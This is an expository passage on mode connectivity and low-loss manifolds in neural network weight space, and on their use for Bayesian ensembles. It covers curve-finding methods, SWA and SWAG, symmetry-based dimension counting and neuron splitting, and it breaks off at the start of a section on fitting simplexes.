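# Manifolds of low-loss neural network solutions and their use for Bayesian ensembles

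## Background: paths between trained networks and Bayesian averaging

A low-loss manifold is a connected, multi-dimensional set of weight settings at which a neural network performs about as well as it does after ordinary training. Research on these sets grew rapidly in 2018, when two groups independently joined separately trained networks by curved paths along which performance barely changes. Until then, most researchers had pictured each trained network in its own separate low-loss region. Researchers later sampled many networks from the connected regions and averaged their predictions to approximate Bayesian inference, which weights every possible network by its probability given the data.

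### Trained networks and the paths between them

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Weight space, in which each point is one complete setting of the weights, has about a million dimensions even for a fairly small image classifier. Training starts at a random point in this space and usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the error on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The error measure is called the loss, and the loss surface is the loss plotted as a height over weight space. A solution, or mode, is a low-loss weight setting that training has reached.

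Drawings of the loss surface usually show each solution at the bottom of its own bowl. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) describes two observations that supported this picture. The number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights, even in simple networks, and the loss is high along the straight line between two solutions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the image classifier VGG-16 misclassifies about 7% of test images at either of two solutions and 90% halfway between them, which is no better than guessing.

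A straight line is only one route, however. Garipov and colleagues kept two trained networks $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ fixed and looked for a curve between them with a single movable point $\theta$, itself a full setting of the weights. One choice of curve was the quadratic Bezier curve,

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)\big[(1-t)\,\hat w_1 + t\,\theta\big] + t\,\big[(1-t)\,\theta + t\,\hat w_2\big], \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

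and the other was a polygonal chain, two straight segments that meet at $\theta$. To train the curve, they drew a random $t$ between 0 and 1, loaded the weights $\phi_\theta(t)$ into the network, ran a batch of training data through it, and moved $\theta$ so as to lower the loss. For the Bezier curve, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the network's ordinary gradient at $\phi_\theta(t)$ multiplied by $2t(1-t)$, the total weight of $\theta$ in the formula, so points near the middle pull on the bend hardest. Repeating the step minimises the average loss $\int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt$. An epoch (one pass over the training data) usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of normal training.

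The table gives the highest test error that Garipov and colleagues measured among 121 evenly spaced values of $t$ on each path. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes. ResNets are deep networks with shortcut connections between layers, and a Wide ResNet has fewer but wider layers.

| Network and data | Trained endpoints | Straight segment | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
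|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity. It is usually measured by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along a path exceeds the straight-line interpolation of the losses at its ends. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the barrier in training loss is about 5.45 on the straight segment and about 0.02 on the Bezier curve. In the table, the chain for the Wide ResNet reaches a test error of 10.4%, although its training loss never exceeds 0.037. The procedure controls only the training loss, and a flat training loss does not guarantee a flat test error. The method also worked,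 though less well, on a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the network predicts, was about 79 at the ends and peaked at 84 on the curve, compared with 616 on the straight segment.

More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. Two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, trained with different random seeds, had bends 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart. The networks along a path can also compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint of a ResNet-164 curve and a second network further along it. From about $t = 0.4$ onwards, the pair did as well as the two endpoints together, whereas averaging would have gained nothing if every network on the curve computed the same function.

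*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reached the same result at about the same time, using a method from molecular physics. Its algorithm, AutoNEB, starts with a few points on the straight line between two solutions and moves each one downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that no point slides back towards an end. It keeps the points evenly spaced and adds new ones wherever the loss peaks between neighbours. One run takes about as much computation as training the network once. The group trained ten solutions for each architecture. For DenseNet-40-12 (a network in which each layer feeds many later ones) on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.0008 at the solutions to 0.0046 at the highest point of the paths, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network, and the test error rose from 5.6% to 6.0%. The increases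 were larger for small networks and harder data. Test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.4% to 23.6% for a plain network with one convolutional layer of 12 channels, and training loss on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.043 to 0.298 for ResNet-56.

Draxler and colleagues conjectured from this that the part of weight space where the loss is below some low threshold is connected. The evidence is good but limited to ten solutions per architecture, all found by the same kind of training. Low-loss settings that SGD never reaches might still be disconnected from the rest.

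### From a loss to a posterior

Turned upside down, a loss surface is also a picture of a probability distribution. Let $D$ be the training data, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and let $p(w)$ be the prior, the probability density that someone assigns to the weights before seeing any data. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the density after the data have come in:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

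Now suppose the loss is the summed negative log-likelihood plus a prior term,

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w).$$

If the loss $L(w)$ is the negative log posterior up to an additive constant, then $p(w \mid D) \propto \exp(-L(w))$, so weights with low loss have high posterior density. Standard training already uses a loss of this form. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is a negative log-likelihood, and that weight decay, which penalises large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

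The loss $L$ is summed over training examples, whereas training software normally reports the loss per example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the rise of 0.0038 on the DenseNet paths is a rise of 190 in $L$. Ignoring the prior, this lowers the posterior density at the highest-loss point by a factor of $e^{190}$. But the loss along a path doesn't determine how much probability lies around it, because the probability of a region is its density times its volume. In a million dimensions, a region 0.02% wider in every direction has about $e^{200}$ times the volume, which is enough to offset the lower density.

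Ordinary training picks one point $\hat w$ near the top of the posterior and predicts with $p(y^* \mid x^*, \hat w)$. A Bayesian instead averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average,

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

for a new input $x^*$ and a possible label $y^*$. Where many plausible networks disagree about $x^*$, the average spreads its probability over several labels, and the uncertainty becomes visible. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners draw $S$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior and use the Monte Carlo estimate

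$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_s).$$

The standard way to sample weight settings from the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It runs a random walk through weight space, designed to spend time in each region in proportion to the posterior probability there. Once the walk has settled down, the points it visits serve as samples. Successive points are similar to one another, and the walk can take a very long time to cross regions of low probability.

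### Scoring probabilistic predictions

Accuracy alone cannot show whether averaging was worth the trouble, because it ignores how sure the network was. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test data is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $y_i$ is the true label. Lower is better, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. The log posterior predictive density (LPPD) is a score for sets of sampled networks, which Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, define as

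$$\mathrm{LPPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_s)\right).$$

It equals minus the NLL of the averaged prediction, so higher is better. It can be positive in regression problems, where the $p$ are densities rather than probabilities.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). The expected calibration error (ECE) groups test predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Guo and colleagues found that deep networks were badly overconfident, while an older, five-layer network was not. They also found that temperature scaling, a correction with one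 parameter, worked surprisingly well. It divides the network's logits (the raw outputs from which it computes probabilities) by a constant $T$ chosen to minimize NLL on held-out data. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

A network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs might assign a probability of 0.9 to its predicted label on each of ten test images and be correct on eight.

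- The NLL is $-(8\ln 0.9 + 2\ln 0.1)/10 \approx 0.545$.
- All ten predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$.
- With $T \approx 1.58$, each 0.9 becomes 0.8. The ECE drops to zero and the NLL to about 0.500, while the network still gets eight right. (In practice the value of $T$ would come from other images.)

Suppose a second network gives 0.9 to the correct answer on one of the two images that the first got wrong. The average of the two networks' probabilities for that answer is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69, while the average of their logarithms is −1.20. The LPPD averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a set of networks scores higher when their mistakes are on different images.

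The temperature $T$ in temperature scaling acts on one network's outputs after training, while the temperature in tempering reshapes the posterior itself. Maddox and colleagues tuned temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and found that it was no longer effective on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes but different images.

### Several networks for less than the price of several

The simplest way to get a set of networks is to train them one by one. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended training five networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of the training examples, and averaging their predicted probabilities. Every network trains on the whole training set; giving each a different random resample of the data made results worse. These deep ensembles matched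 or beat the approximate Bayesian methods of the time at estimating uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented them as an alternative to Bayesian averaging, arguing that Bayesian averaging gradually selects the single best model while an ensemble combines several. Many later researchers nonetheless treat a deep ensemble as a rough version of the Monte Carlo estimate, with one point per mode. Five networks require five times as much computation as one, both for training and for each prediction.

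Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) came out of the work on connecting curves. Garipov and colleagues reasoned that if low-loss paths run through every solution, a network's weights can move away from a solution without raising the loss. FGE trains one network for about 80% of the normal time, then raises and lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of SGD's steps, in cycles of two to four epochs. It saves a copy of the network each time the learning rate reaches its minimum, and averages the copies' predictions. On CIFAR-100, with the training time of one ResNet-164, FGE had an error of 20.2%, against 21.5% for the single network. With three times that training time, FGE had an error of 18.2%, against 18.6% for an ensemble of independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, also with triple the training time, the independent ResNets had the lower error, at 3.8% against 4.0%.

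FGE saves on training, but each prediction still requires running every copy. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), from Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, averages the weights themselves and ends up with one network. SGD with a large or cyclical learning rate tends to circle the edge of a flat region of good weights, and the average of the points it visits lies nearer the middle. For nearby points this comes close to averaging predictions. Write each point as $w_i = w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \Delta_i$, where the deviations $\Delta_i$ sum to zero, and expand the network's output $f$ around the average:

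$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(w_i) - f(w_{\mathrm{SWA}}) = \Big\langle \nabla f(w_{\mathrm{SWA}}),\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i \Big\rangle + O(\Delta^2) = O(\Delta^2).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the size of the largest deviation. The first-order term vanishes, although individual networks differ from one another to first order. The argument holds only if the points are close together, and SWA stays within one basin. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWA raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.8% within the normal training time, matching an FGE ensemble.

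Maddox and colleagues extended SWA to use the spread of the points that SGD visits, which SWA discards. Their method, SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), fits a Gaussian distribution to these points, with the SWA solution as its mean. A full covariance matrix for millions of weights would be too large to store, so SWAG adds a diagonal part, with one variance per weight, to a low-rank part built from the last few deviations from the running mean. Sampling 30 networks from this Gaussian and averaging their predictions gives an approximate Bayesian model average around one solution. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, one SWAG run had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three independently trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. The SWAG run took about a fifth of the compute needed to train the five networks. An ensemble of three separate SWAG runs had the best NLL, 0.618, so sampling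 around several solutions worked better than either sampling around one or averaging the solutions alone.

### What a connected region offers the integral

The Bayesian model average is an integral over all of weight space, which a deep ensemble approximates with a handful of points. If the posterior consisted of narrow, isolated peaks, one point per peak would be a reasonable summary, apart from the question of how to weight the peaks. If good solutions instead form one broad region, five points leave nearly all of it unsampled. Adding a member to a deep ensemble requires another full training run. Drawing another sample from a region that has already been mapped may take very little compute, so the same compute budget could provide dozens or hundreds of samples for estimating the integral.

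In a small test of this, Garipov and colleagues trained a chain with one bend between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the predictions of 50 evenly spaced networks along it. The error was 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints and 21.0% for three independent networks. The chain therefore only matched the three independent networks, and it took about as much training as they did because the bend needed its own training run. Networks far from the three defining points were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced the chain's error to 20.7%. Sampling also took some computation. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals using averages over the data, so every new weight setting needs a pass through the training data to recompute those averages.

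The same group suggested that MCMC walks might use the paths as bridges between modes. Sommer and colleagues caution that two modes are effectively disconnected for a sampler that cannot in practice cross the low-density stretch between them, even if a path between them exists in theory. A curve also has no volume in weight space, so an average along it leaves out every direction but one, however many points it uses. The case for sampling a connected region depends on the region having width, and Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that the low-loss sets joining trained networks do extend in many dimensions.

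## Why low-loss regions have many dimensions: symmetry and spare parameters

Low-loss regions have many dimensions partly because a large network has more weights than its training data can determine, and partly because some changes to the weights leave the network's function unchanged. Only varying the spare weights can improve a Bayesian average, because networks that compute the same function make the same predictions.

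### Counting equations

Take a network with $d$ weights and $r$ outputs, and a training set of $n$ examples. A network that fits every example exactly satisfies

$$f_w(x_i) = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

which is a system of $nr$ equations in $d$ unknowns. Each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions, just as one equation in three-dimensional space leaves a surface and two leave a curve. The zero-loss set should therefore have dimension $d - nr$.

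Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that this count is correct when the loss is the squared error, no two inputs are identical, and the activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input) is smooth. The proof collects all the errors $f_w(x_i) - y_i$ into one map $H$ from weight space to $\mathbb{R}^{nr}$, so the zero-loss set consists of the weights that $H$ sends to zero. If, at each of these points, small changes to the weights can move the errors in every direction, the set is a smooth surface of dimension $d - nr$. By Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, this condition can be made to hold with an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

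The theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty. Cooper proved that it is not empty for certain smooth activation functions when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as training examples. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), adds that exact solutions probably exist in much narrower networks.

One very small network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If it is trained on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, its zero-loss set is the hyperbola $ab = 1$, which has dimension $2 - 1 = 1$. If the label is 0 instead, the zero-loss set is the pair of axes, which cross at the origin and so do not form a smooth curve there. Changing the label to 0.001 turns the cross back into a hyperbola. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that a network with smooth activations will almost never reach such a crossing point during standard training.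 The hyperbola has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, so counting dimensions does not establish that the set is connected.

Fitting ten outputs exactly on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives 500,000 equations. For a network with 15 million weights, the exact solutions then form a set with 14.5 million dimensions, so the training data fix only about one direction in thirty.

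Most image classifiers use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a corner at zero and so fails Cooper's smoothness condition. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, proved a counterpart to Cooper's result for ReLU networks with one output. Near almost every weight setting, the weights that give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs form a set of dimension $d - \mathrm{rank}(J)$, where each row of the Jacobian matrix $J$ is the gradient of the output on one input with respect to the weights. Since $J$ has one row per equation, this dimension is at least $d$ minus the number of equations, and it is larger when the rows are linearly dependent. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, trained networks on the MNIST handwritten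 digits and found that this rank falls during training.

### From zero loss to low loss

Unlike squared error, cross-entropy does not reach zero at any finite weight setting. For this reason, *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021), which restates Cooper's theorem for several outputs, leaves cross-entropy out. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the other. Its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-5}) \approx 0.0067$. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the gap and cuts the loss to 0.000045. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up these weights keeps lowering the loss, so there is no minimum at finite weights in this direction. Weight decay creates one, but the cross-entropy there is above zero, so the $nr$ equations do not describe it.

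The count can also give too few dimensions. On CIFAR-100, 50,000 images and 100 classes make five million equations, while ResNet-164 has only about 1.7 million weights. With more equations than weights, there should be no exact solution, yet Garipov and colleagues joined two such networks by a low-loss curve. To reach a low cross-entropy, a classifier only has to score the correct class well above the others. This requirement is a set of inequalities, which can limit how far the weights move but do not remove dimensions.

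The same is true of any loss threshold. The loss changes continuously with the weights, so every point strictly below the threshold has a small ball of points around it that are below it too. The set of low-loss weights therefore has all $d$ dimensions of weight space, and its "dimension" can only mean the number of directions in which it extends far. Near a minimum, the loss rises by roughly $\tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2$, where $u_i$ is the distance moved in direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction (an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). If the loss may rise by $\varepsilon$, the region extends a distance of

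$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$$

in direction $i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this is 0.01 where the curvature is 100, and 1 where the curvature is 0.01.

Cooper showed that at a typical exact solution, $nr$ of the curvatures are positive and the other $d - nr$ are zero. Experiments on trained networks usually find many curvatures close to zero rather than exactly zero, so the number of dimensions depends on how small a curvature must be to count as zero. The ten dimensions that Benton and colleagues measured are a lower bound.

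### Permutation and rescaling

A function-preserving direction is a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same for every possible input, so it exists whatever the training data are.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer of 512 neurons has $512!$ orderings, which is more than $10^{1166}$. Researchers use this symmetry to align two networks before joining them. But the symmetry adds no dimensions to a low-loss region, because it produces separate copies of a solution, not a continuous path between them.

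ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its input) by a positive number $s$ multiplies its output by $s$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing the outgoing weights by $s$ cancels the change, so each hidden neuron provides one direction in which the parameters can move without changing the network's output. A network with 5,000 hidden neurons has 5,000 such directions, far fewer than the 14.5 million in the CIFAR-10 count.

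Weight decay stops these directions from being flat. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $(3, 4)$ and outgoing weight 5. Its squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) is $9 + 16 + 25 = 50$. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one doesn't change the output but raises the squared norm to 106.25. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the squared norm has a single minimum along each rescaling curve. With one output, the minimum is where the norm of the incoming weights equals the absolute value of the outgoing weight, as it does for $(3, 4)$ and 5. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior density therefore peaks at one point on the curve.

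Symmetry can sometimes account for the whole zero-loss set. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, studied linear networks, which multiply the input by $l$ matrices of size $h \times h$ and have no activation function, trained on $h$ linearly independent inputs. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers does not change the product, and these insertions provide $(l-1)h^2$ dimensions. Counting equations gives the same number, because subtracting $h^2$ equations from $lh^2$ weights leaves $(l-1)h^2$. Every zero-loss network in this family computes the same function.

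Zhao and colleagues also counted the separate pieces of this set. There are $2^{l-1}$, however wide the layers are, because a matrix cannot change continuously from a positive determinant to a negative one while remaining invertible. For a three-layer network with one neuron per layer, adding a skip connection reduced the number of pieces from four to three. In layers with at least two neurons, swapping two of them flips the sign of a determinant, so any two zero-loss solutions can be joined once the neurons of one are suitably reordered.

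### Splitting a neuron

Extra neurons provide another source of function-preserving directions. Rügamer analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $M$ neurons, trained with weight decay to learn a function that needs only $M^* < M$ neurons. With unlimited data, the best network computes exactly this function and has the smallest squared norm that allows it to do so. Each of its neurons is then a scaled copy of one true neuron. Let $\omega^*$ contain all the incoming and outgoing weights of a true neuron, and suppose that $k$ neurons copy it. Their weights are

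$$\omega_m = \sqrt{c_m}\;\omega^*, \qquad c_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{k} c_m = 1.$$

The possible values of the coefficients $c_m$ form a simplex, which is a segment for two copies and a triangle for three. Each copy's incoming and outgoing weights are scaled by $\sqrt{c_m}$, so its output and its squared norm are both $c_m$ times the original. Summed over the copies, the outputs and squared norms equal their original values, so the likelihood and the Gaussian prior are constant on the simplex.

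The table splits the neuron from the rescaling example into two copies with coefficients 0.36 and 0.64, whose square roots are 0.6 and 0.8.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Contribution at $x = (1, 1)$ | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | (3, 4) | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| First copy | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 12.6 | 18 |
| Second copy | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 22.4 | 32 |
| Both copies together | | | 35 | 50 |

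Moving the first coefficient gradually from 1 to 0 transfers the neuron's whole contribution to the second copy. In weight space this path is a quarter circle, because the squares of $\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$ add up to one. The path has no loss barrier, but the straight line between its endpoints does. Halfway along that line, each copy has half the original incoming weights and half the original outgoing weight, so it contributes a quarter of the original output, and the total drops from 35 to 17.5.

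A true neuron with $k$ copies provides $k - 1$ dimensions, so the whole network has $M - M^*$ of them if every neuron is a copy of a true neuron. One of the networks in Rügamer's experiments had 40 neurons and five inputs, and its target function had five neurons. Splitting gives this network $40 - 5 = 35$ function-preserving dimensions among its 240 weights.

### When swapped copies are connected

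A network with only as many neurons as it needs can have permuted copies that no zero-loss path connects. For example, suppose a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases is trained on the target $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with enough data to fix the function completely. The target bends along the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, and each neuron can produce only one bend, so in every exact solution one neuron responds only to $x_1$ and the other only to $x_2$. Swapping the two neurons gives another exact solution. Along any continuous path between the two solutions, the first neuron's incoming weights would have to turn from one axis to the other or shrink to zero on the way, and the network would stop fitting the data. Rescaling gives each copy two dimensions, so the zero-loss set consists of two separate two-dimensional sheets.

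A third neuron removes the obstacle. Write $(A, B, 0)$ for a network whose first neuron handles $x_1$, whose second handles $x_2$ and whose third is idle. Three transfers exchange the first two neurons:

$$(A, B, 0) \to (0, B, A) \to (B, 0, A) \to (B, A, 0).$$

Each transfer splits a neuron and then moves its whole contribution to the copy, so the output and the squared norm stay constant throughout.

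Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that adding one neuron to every hidden layer of a minimal network joins its isolated zero-loss solutions into a single connected set. A minimal network is one that can reach zero loss, but not with any neuron removed. The theorem assumes that the minimal network's solution is unique apart from permutation, so hidden layers of widths $r_1, r_2, \dots$ give $r_1!\,r_2!\cdots$ isolated solutions. The proof uses two moves. The incoming weights of a neuron can change freely if its outgoing weights are zero, and outgoing weight can shift between two neurons with identical incoming weights as long as the sum stays the same. When a single hidden layer grows from three neurons to four, six isolated solutions become a connected set of 60 flat pieces. The theorem covers smooth activation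 functions and excludes ReLU, for which rescaling creates further solutions, but both moves also work for ReLU.

Rügamer showed, however, that the regions belonging to different assignments of neurons meet only where at least one $c_m$ is zero, meaning some neuron is completely idle. These meeting points take up no volume, so a sampler whose steps are small and vary smoothly with its position will almost surely never reach one and will stay within a single assignment. In experiments with a standard MCMC method that does not strictly meet these conditions, the expected number of switches was still below one per chain.

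### Connecting networks that compute different functions

Networks trained from different random starts are not usually exact copies of one another, so symmetry alone does not explain the paths between them. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, based their explanation on dropout stability. A ReLU network is $\varepsilon$-dropout-stable if one can switch off at least half the neurons in its hidden layers, rescale the others, and raise the loss by no more than $\varepsilon$. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that a chain of straight segments joins any two such networks, $A$ and $B$, and that the loss on it never exceeds the higher of the two endpoint losses by more than $\varepsilon$. The construction works as follows:

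1. Reduce $A$ to half its neurons, one layer at a time.
2. Build the reduced version of $B$ from the idle neurons. Their outgoing weights to the output layer are zero, so the output does not change.
3. Shift the output layer's weights from $A$'s half of the network to $B$'s half.
4. Move $B$'s neurons to their proper positions and restore the ones that are missing.

During the third step, the output of the whole network is

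$$(1-t)\,f_{A'}(x) + t\,f_{B'}(x),$$

where $A'$ and $B'$ are the reduced networks. The loss is a convex function of the output, so the loss of this mixture cannot exceed the larger of the two separate losses. In the middle of the path, a single network is averaging the outputs of two smaller ones that may compute different functions. Low-loss paths of this kind can therefore pass through networks that make different predictions.

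The assumption is plausible for real networks. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three layers of 32 filters on MNIST without dropout, and found the networks fairly dropout-stable when they picked the best of 20 random reduced networks. They also built a path between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed fairly low along this path, but it reached 2.34 on the straight line between the two networks, where accuracy fell to 10%.

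Wider networks are more dropout-stable. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied SGD with squared loss on a stream of fresh examples. For a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and a small enough learning rate, they proved that the loss rises along a connecting path by at most order $\sqrt{\log N / N}$. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 reduces this bound about sevenfold. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with training time, so the result explains why barriers shrink with width better than it explains their actual size. This trend agrees with the larger barriers that Draxler and colleagues found in small networks.

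These results do not show that all good solutions are connected. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset on which some of the best solutions are disconnected, even though two hidden neurons are enough to fit the data. This is compatible with the result of Şimşek and colleagues, who joined the copies of one minimal solution, because a finite dataset can have other exact solutions outside that set. Guarantees that cover all solutions require very wide layers. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem by Nguyen for networks with piecewise linear activations and layers that narrow towards the output. It requires the first hidden layer to have more neurons than there are training examples, which means at least 50,001 for CIFAR-10.

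### Weight uncertainty without predictive uncertainty

In simple statistical models, the posterior shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate. Rügamer showed that this fails for the weights of a network with function-preserving directions, even when its predictions become certain. The variance of a prediction splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(f_w(x)\big),$$

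where $w$ follows the posterior. The first term is noise in the data, and the second is disagreement among plausible networks. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on weight settings that compute the true function, so $\mathrm{Var}_w(f_w(x))$ falls to zero. The weights themselves remain spread over all the permutations and all the ways of splitting neurons.

Rügamer also derived the posterior distribution over these splits. For a network with $p$ inputs, the coefficients $c_m$ follow a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for shares that add up to one) with every parameter equal to $(p+1)/2$. With two copies and five inputs, each coefficient has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.19, and more data do not reduce this spread. The density and the prior are constant along the simplex, so the distribution depends on how much volume of weight space lies close to each split,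 and here more volume lies close to even splits. Samples from networks trained on 64 to 16,384 examples closely followed the predicted distribution.

A hundred samples that differ only in how they split the neuron in the table would all contribute 35 at $x = (1, 1)$, so their average would also be 35. Rügamer's experiments also compared posterior sampling with a deep ensemble of ten members. With ten hidden neurons and 64 training examples, the root mean squared error on test data was 0.225 for sampling and 0.269 for the ensemble. With 2,048 examples, the errors were 0.201 and 0.202. With 40 neurons and 64 examples, however, sampling had the higher error, at 0.299 compared with 0.258 for the ensemble. The exact theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior, although deeper networks have the same symmetries and others.

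Widely scattered weights are therefore poor evidence that predictions vary or that a sampler has failed to converge, because the sampler may be moving among weight settings that compute the same function. Rügamer found that convergence checks became more accurate once they accounted for variation due to splitting.

Function-preserving directions may nevertheless be a small minority of the flat directions in a trained network. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues compared the rank of the Jacobian on the training inputs with the highest rank it can reach on any set of inputs. The number of weights minus this highest rank is the number of directions that preserve the function, at least to first order. In the MNIST networks, the highest rank stayed close to the number of weights, so there were few such directions, but the rank on the training inputs was lower. The difference between the two ranks is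 the number of directions that leave the training outputs unchanged but alter the output for some other input. Networks sampled along these directions can make different predictions on new data. However, the rank describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so it does not determine how far the weights can move in such a direction before the loss rises.

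## Fitting a simplex of low-loss networks

A low-loss curve between two solutions could run through a thin tube or be one of many routes across a wide region, and the flat directions around a single solution don't show which. Researchers have tested this by fitting simplexes into the region. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few points. With $n+1$ points it has $n$ dimensions, unless the points all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace. If every network in such a simplex has low loss, the region extends in $n$ directions at once, and choosing new averaging weights is enough to produce another low-loss network.

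### Wedges and connectors

Fort and Jastrzebski (2019), in *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, extended low-loss paths from pairs of solutions to larger groups. They started from a model of the whole landscape in which the low-loss set is a union of many overlapping slabs, called wedges. In a weight space of $D$ dimensions, each wedge is long in $n$ directions and thin in the remaining $s = D - n$, where $s$ is much smaller than $D$. They chose this model because it reproduces several known observations at once, and did not derive it from the structure of neural networks.

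Their toy version has one wedge for every choice of $n$ coordinate axes, and the loss at a point is its distance from the nearest wedge. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the $s = D - n$ coordinates with the smallest absolute values. With $D = 3$ and $n = 2$, the wedges are the three coordinate planes. The points $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 3)$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint $(1.5, 4, 1.5)$ has a loss of 1.5. A path between them that turns at $(0, 4, 0)$, on the line where their two planes meet, has zero loss throughout.

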